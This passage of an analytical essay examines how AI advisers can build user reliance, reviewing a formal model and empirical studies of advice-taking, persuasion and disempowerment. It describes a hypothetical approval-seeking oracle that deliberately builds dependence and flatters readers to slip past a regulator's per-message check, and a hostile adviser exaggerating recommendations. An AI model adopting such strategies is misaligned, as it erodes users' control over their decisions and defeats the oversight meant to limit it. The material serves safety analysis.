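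The change in behaviour is abrupt, but its effect at 16 rounds is tiny. The oracle sends one reliance-building message, and the student's reliance reaches 1%. The oracle's net gain is 0.002, or less than 0.02% of the approval it earns in the session, and real training might never find so small an advantage. By the same formulas, the effect is much larger in longer sessions.

| Rounds per session | Reliance-building messages | Reliance reached |
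|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No resets | 64 | 47% |

In this example the student's guaranteed loss per round is exactly ε, so at 47% reliance the oracle could make the student copy nearly half the time.

### A check at deployment

Suppose a regulator confirms at launch that readers ignore an oracle, and afterwards checks that no message shifts their behaviour by more than ε, the probability that a reader follows the oracle's advice. Every message will pass, even if ε has grown since launch, because advice followed with probability ε can't shift behaviour by more than ε.

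This check is easy to defeat because its limit rises with reliance. Even if a stricter regulator kept the limit at its original level, the oracle could send a message that flatters the reader while recommending exactly what they were about to do, which shifts nothing in that round. Oberman points out that no limit on the displacement from a single message would catch this.

He also proves that a certificate based only on the starting level of reliance can't guarantee a useful limit on later losses, because it doesn't account for how far ahead the oracle plans. For any starting level below 100%, and any proposed limit below a total loss, there is a γ for which the student's loss eventually exceeds the limit. This doesn't mean every deployment ends badly. A regulator who knew γ and the other numbers could calculate the stopping point, which is about 47% in the example.

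For the same reason, tests in short conversations may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in a product with a long memory. A reward that makes honest answers the best strategy in short conversations can make building reliance the best strategy once the model has a long memory.

### Caps and resets

Oberman compares two safeguards by dividing the reader's loss into parts:

loss = value lost through changes already made + value the reader can no longer guarantee − credit for actual help

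A cap keeps ε below some level ε̄ whatever happens in the conversation. It limits the second part to ε̄/(1 − γ)², even for a hostile oracle, but it doesn't remove the motive to build reliance up to the cap. It also limits the influence of good advice. A dam authority that followed only one in ten of its oracle's warnings would ignore nine out of ten correct ones.

A reset returns reliance to a low level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, building reliance never pays, and the oracle has no motive to do it. The longest session for which this holds is

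1 + ln(stopping point) / ln γ

or 15.6 rounds in the student's case. But this works only for an oracle that wants approval. One with another aim could send reliance-building messages in every round and raise the student's reliance to 13% by the last round of a 15-round session. With η = 0.1, it could reach 77%.

Developers can reset an AI's memory, but they can't reset a reader's habit of relying on it. Limiting session length can still remove the AI's motive to build that reliance, provided that its reward covers only the current session, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's episodic designs. If the reader is already reliant, the AI has even less to gain from building more reliance. But the reader still begins the next session as reliant as before.

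Neither a cap on influence nor resets reverse changes already made to the world. Suppose a farmer follows 1% of an adviser's suggestions, a cap keeps that share from rising, and the adviser suggests selling the farm every week. If the farmer can't buy it back, the chance that the farm has been sold passes 50% after 69 weeks and reaches 95% after 300. Resets don't help either, because the adviser can rebuild some influence in each session and use it before the session ends.

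This seems to conflict with Oberman's proof that a cap limits the farmer's total loss as calculated on the first day. If the farm is worth one point a week and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the expected loss is 3.2 points out of 20, within the cap's limit of 4. The figure is low because discounting gives little weight to distant losses, but after 300 weeks the farmer will probably have lost everything that was at stake.

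The model overestimates this danger because it treats the farmer's response to each week's suggestion as independent of the earlier ones. A farmer who has refused 50 times will probably refuse again.

### Three messages and 1.58 bits

The student's oracle has only three possible messages, so its output channel carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per round. This limit stays the same in every round, while the oracle's influence grows.

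The oracle's growing influence can be measured by the capacity of the channel from its message to the student's action. When the oracle recommends solving the problem, the student always does so, and when it recommends copying, the student copies with probability ε, the student's reliance on the oracle. The capacity of this channel is about 0.005 bits a round when reliance is 1%, 0.30 bits when it is 47%, and 1 bit when the student always obeys. The capacity of the output channel is an upper limit on the oracle's influence, which gets closer to that limit as the student's reliance grows.

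The counting bound still holds but becomes harder to apply. If an instruction is harmful whenever someone follows it, its risk rises from 1% to 47% as a reader's reliance grows from 1% to 47%. Testers who try random messages on new readers will therefore underestimate the risk. They would need to test whole sequences of messages to measure how early messages change the way readers treat later ones.

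A lifetime budget of bits helps because it ends the relationship. With 30 bits, the student's oracle could send 18 messages. It would benefit from using two of them to build reliance, which would leave reliance at about 2%. But if the designers let the oracle choose from only two possible messages each round instead of three, the same budget would last for 30 rounds, so a narrower channel would allow a longer relationship and more reliance.

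Short messages might still protect readers, because a "yes" or "no" gives an oracle little opportunity to flatter anyone. That would probably make η lower than it is for pages of friendly text, but Oberman sets η by assumption and doesn't relate it to message length.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Oberman acknowledges that describing reliance with a single number is a caricature. People may follow an AI's advice on medicines and ignore its advice on money. A regulator who measured 5% reliance overall could miss a reader who follows every instruction about one dangerous drug. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' preferences among AI advisers changed when they moved from reading advice to choosing advisers for new tasks. When the task was to let an AI draft advice to friends, 27% chose to have no adviser.

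The model's reader also uses advice only by obeying it. A real driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a reader who can make such inferences can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so his limit on the loss still holds. He doesn't know whether the inferring reader's guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

But the guarantee assumes that the reader makes the best possible use of the messages, which can include ignoring them. Real readers can form false beliefs from what they read. A driver who never obeys a recommended turn may still abandon a good route after reading a false report that a bridge is closed, and a cap on obedience doesn't limit this effect. Oberman also leaves out advice that changes what people want.

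Another assumption, which he calls "echo", is that the oracle can recommend anything the reader could have done alone. Under this assumption, relying more on the oracle never improves the outcome the reader can guarantee. The assumption is realistic for a language model that can write any text, but it may fail for an oracle that picks from a short list. Suppose a surgical adviser can only name procedures that specialists have checked, and each is better than anything a trainee would do unaided. The more the trainee obeys, the better the worst case becomes. A list of any length can therefore make reliance safe if every item on it is good. A short list can still be unsafe, as with the student's list, where two of the three items recommend copying.

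The results about motive depend heavily on the approval reward, especially on c, the approval that an oracle gives up when it builds reliance. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.1 in the student's case, building reliance would increase the oracle's total approval in sessions of seven rounds. If c were zero, two rounds would be enough. If c were 0.2, building reliance wouldn't increase total approval in sessions of any length. If flattery earned more approval than a helpful answer, even an oracle that maximized only the current round's approval would flatter.

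Some evidence suggests that an AI often loses no approval by building reliance, and may even gain some. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering AI's answers higher than those of one that didn't flatter, trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models for users' well-being, observes that developers who train on users' preferences mostly reward the next reply and seldom measure long-term results. In Oberman's model, such short-sighted training would be a protection if building reliance lowered approval, but it offers no protection if flattery raises approval immediately.

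There is less evidence for α, the extra approval that comes from reliance itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This fits the model but doesn't show that reliance caused the approval, because users may have liked being agreed with or wanted someone else to decide.

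Developers also don't always train directly on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots with user data, reports that predictions of thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward because users tended to give the ratings at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers, which weakens the pressure towards flattery without removing it.

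If an adviser gets no approval bonus, the patience threshold rises to 1 and the adviser never gains from building reliance. A counterfactual oracle gets no such bonus, and neither would the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

### Losing the ability to do without advice

Oberman compares the reader with a version of the same person who never had an adviser and whose skills stay the same. He acknowledges that real skills fade with disuse and resetting reliance doesn't restore them. He also notes that the people who enforce a cap may rely on AI too, so the cap might not stay fixed. As of early December 2026, the paper has no known published response.

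Skill can fade even if the adviser has no motive to build reliance. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms whose workers use AI. The model includes a known paradox of automation, in which a more reliable system needs human help less often and so gives people less practice at helping. In the online post *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, the writer suspects that good advice drives growing reliance, and tries to write a first draft of important decisions before asking an AI.

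*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this process mathematically. A learner has a skill θ between 0 and 1 and delegates a share p of similar tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The average error on a task is (1 − θ)² for the learner and (1 − θₐ)² for the AI. The learner's skill improves with independent work and decays with delegation, and delegation grows whenever the AI's average error is smaller than the learner's. In Oberman's model, by contrast, reliance does not depend on the quality of the advice.

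If the learner always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of the decay. With Δ = 2, delegating 10% of tasks for ever leaves the learner with a skill of 0.82. But if delegation responds to performance, there are only two stable outcomes. The learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which.

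In one example, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and the learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. The average error is 0.33 at first, lower than the learner's 0.36 alone. It eventually falls to 0.25, the AI's error, whereas without AI, the learner would have improved until the error was zero. A better AI makes this outcome more likely because it outperforms more learners before they have had time to improve.

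A cap may therefore do more good than Oberman expects. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner with Δ = 2 who starts with a skill above 0.82 can't fall below that level if a cap stops them from delegating more than 10% of tasks. The model is meant to show general patterns and its numbers don't come from measurements of people, so nobody should use it to set a real cap. But it illustrates a danger that remains even if developers remove the approval reward. Readers may rely on an honest adviser because it is better than they are, and lose the skill they need to notice when it is wrong.

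## How far people act on what AI tells them

How readily readers come to rely on advice is an assumption in Oberman's model, and the bounds on capacity don't include reliance at all. Finding out how much influence an AI adviser has in practice requires measuring what its readers do.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists worked out how to measure the use of advice by studying human advisers, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI. If the question has a few fixed answers, they count how often people switch to the adviser's answer. If the answer is a number, they use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice. The person makes an estimate, sees the recommendation and then gives a final estimate:

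weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Suppose a dam engineer expects the river to rise by 40 cm, an AI recommends 60, and she settles on 48. She has moved 8 of the 20 cm between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she had adopted it completely.

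In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave advice from a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert a weight of 0.44. The calculation left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because a tiny revision there produces a large ratio. It also counted ratios below 0 as 0, which hides people who moved away from the advice. Fitting one weight to all the forecasts instead raised the estimate for the personal AI to 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70.

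An average of 0.41 can mean that everyone moves 41% of the way toward the advice, or that 41% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. Oberman's model assumes something like the second. The difference matters if, for example, the authority evacuates whenever the engineer's forecast exceeds 50 cm. If the engineer's own forecast is 40 cm and the AI's is 60 cm, an engineer who always moves 41% of the way forecasts about 48 cm and never causes an evacuation, while one who adopts the AI's forecast 41% of the time causes an evacuation 41% of the time.

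Following advice only partway also protects the engineer less than it seems to, because an AI that could predict how far she follows its advice could exaggerate. To move her forecast from 40 to 52, it would recommend about 69. If the AI can recommend any whole number from 0 to 100, its answer carries 6.7 bits. Her final forecast, rounded to a whole number, can still take 42 values, or 5.4 bits. Her partial resistance therefore reduces the AI's influence by only 1.3 bits, unless she becomes more sceptical of extreme recommendations.

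### What people did after a conversation

The largest study of whether people follow an AI's personal advice is a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

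People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following even the advice that an automated grader rated as most consequential, and 62% did so when they had described their problem as very severe. Giving the AI their personal details raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The average length of the AI's messages did not differ between people who followed the advice and people who didn't.

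The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the advice. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

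The 75.6% is self-reported and doesn't measure influence, because someone who already meant to see a doctor counts as having followed the AI's advice to see one. Comparing these participants with the hobby group doesn't correct for this, because the hobby group received different advice. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, and a filter removed harmful suggestions before anyone saw them.

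*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included the missing baseline, a group that received no advice. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 and some with another participant. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 64.5. People rated the AI's advice as more convincing, but on average they gave the charity £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

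The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when the researchers gave the model the decision without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

### Persuasion through a narrower channel

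An AI instructed to change people's minds has a much larger effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. They compared the change with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

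In one experiment the researchers also narrowed the AI's channel by instructing it to write messages about as long as those of champion debaters and delaying each reply by about as long as a debater takes to write one. The table compares the AI's results with the debaters' results before and after the debaters received coaching that included practice against the AI.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
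|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | About 14 |
| AI, restricted | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | About 10 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | About 10 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | About 3 | About 8 |

By Shannon's estimate for ordinary English, the restriction cut the AI's output by about four fifths, from roughly 27,000 bits per conversation to 5,000, but reduced the effect by only about 30%. The experiment changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. Even 5,000 bits is far above the range where the counting bound could help.

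The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, whether or not the claims were true. Readers were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with readers' sense that the persuader had lied.

Earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), support the same conclusion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Participants who read a single 200-word message, which gave the AI no chance to respond to them, changed their views roughly two thirds as much as those who had a conversation.

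The 2026 experiments also tested behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. In the lottery experiment, the AI was instructed only to give advice about the decision, and the sums were larger, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. How much an AI influences people over a given channel depends heavily on its goal, so testing a helpful assistant provides little evidence of how much a hostile one would influence them.

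Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. But the effect doesn't need to last for an AI adviser to influence one immediate decision, such as whether to evacuate.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

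Researchers can't ethically push people towards serious harm in experiments, so the evidence on such harm comes from records. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into putting economic growth first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

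Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly looked for conversations that could have such effects. The most common severe kind, in which the AI could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of harm to users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to their actions in 0.018%. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 cases involving beliefs and 18,000 involving actions.

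Some of these users had come to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships as a result. Others had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These rates could be too low or too high. They could be too low because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice later and never mentioned it to the AI. They could be too high because a language model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that can't confirm a rate as low as 0.048%. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce the entire figure. The researchers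 also had no baseline for what the users would have believed or done without the AI.

User ratings don't supply the missing evidence on how far people act on what AI tells them, because people can only complain about harm they have noticed. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users regretted an action received a lower share.

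### Swapping two search results

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for a whole population of users. It extends the idea of performative prediction, in which a forecast influences what it predicts. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the platform took action f. With N users, performative power is

P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

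This measure is the largest average change the platform could cause. Because it is a maximum, an investigator can get a lower bound by measuring the effect of any single action, without knowing how the platform works inside.

Performative power counts each user's change as a positive distance, so opposite changes don't cancel. If an AI led half the people in the lottery experiment to give £10 more and half to give £10 less, the average donation would stay the same, but the AI's performative power would be at least £10. Finding no difference between the groups therefore doesn't prove that the AI had no influence on individuals.

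In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for search engines. An antitrust case motivated their study. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared, taking about 40 milliseconds. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

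When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks for the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third lowered it to about 16%. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, so they don't represent all users, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a shift of two places.

Choosing between the usual order of results and one swap takes one bit. That bit has little influence on a single search. If both orders are equally common, the order and whether the user clicks on Google's top result share only 0.03 bits of mutual information, because most users would make the same choice about that result either way. Across 1,000 searches with the same order, though, the result gets about 430 clicks without the swap and 240 with it, give or take about 15. Variation between users averages out over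 that many searches, so the order can be inferred almost perfectly from the total, and the search engine has almost a full bit of control over that total.

### One model with many readers

When many people read an AI's answers, the number of bits to count depends on whether the AI can give different people different answers. An AI that gives a million people the same five-bit answer has chosen among only 32 messages. If it can choose a separate five-bit answer for each person, it can send five million bits. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question lies in between. With 1,000 yes/no questions, it can send at most 1,000 bits, however many people ask them. This limit doesn't apply to a model that remembers its users or adapts to them.

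Even when everybody receives the same answer, the harm h(m) in the counting bound has to be the harm that follows if all the readers receive message m, not just one of them. Advice to fill up the car today is harmless if one driver gets it, but it could empty the pumps if a million drivers get it on the same morning. Tests on one reader at a time would miss this harm.

If a million people each get a separate yes or no from a hostile AI, it can multiply the risk by as much as two to the power of a million, but only for harms that depend on the combination of answers, such as the result of an election. The same is true of repeated questions. If the harm to each person depends only on their own answer, the AI can at most double each person's risk.

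Performative power depends on both the number of readers and the effect on each. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who regularly use language models ask them for personal advice. The figure may be higher for financial advice, since MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that half of all Americans seek it from AI. If one adult in five had a political conversation with the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, average opinion would shift by 2.6 points at first and by about 0.4 points some months later. These estimates are probably too high for ordinary life, because few people would choose to argue about policy with an AI for 14 minutes.

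Competition should reduce this power. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues show that two firms offering perfect substitutes can have no performative power, because users can leave. In the forecasting experiment, however, adding a second AI did not reduce the total influence of AI advice. The "enterprise" AI alone received a fitted weight of 0.65. When participants saw recommendations from a "personal" AI and the enterprise AI together, the weights were 0.28 and 0.37, which again added up to 0.65 and left 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. If both products ran on the same underlying model, the person would have moved 65% of the way towards a single opinion while believing that two advisers agreed.

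### Good advice and lost control

A high weight of advice can simply be sensible. Suppose the engineer's forecasts are typically wrong by 20 cm and the AI's by 10, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the AI's forecast is then

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

which brings the typical error down to 8.9 cm. At a weight of 0.41 it would be 12.5 cm, so this engineer would be following the AI too little.

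Sharma and colleagues therefore don't treat deference or lost skill as harmful in themselves. Someone who gives up navigating by the stars and uses GPS has lost an ability, but still arrives where they meant to go. By Oberman's measure of power, the same traveller has lost some, because the GPS could send them elsewhere. The two views differ on whether control depends on what happens or on what could happen. Oberman's view is safer when an adviser may be hostile, because a patient deceiver would also give good advice at first.

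Researchers can test whether readers have kept control by making the advice worse and seeing whether they stop following it. The evidence is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice.

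Readers who can't tell right advice from wrong make the most accurate decisions by always following the advice they get. If yes/no advice is right 75% of the time, someone who overrides it at random in one case out of five is right only 65% of the time. But always following the advice would also give a hostile adviser complete control over these readers' decisions.

A narrower channel could make people more likely to act on wrong answers, because a bare "yes" or "no" contains no reasoning to find fault with. A longer answer gives readers something to check, though persuasion experiments suggest that they often miss false claims.
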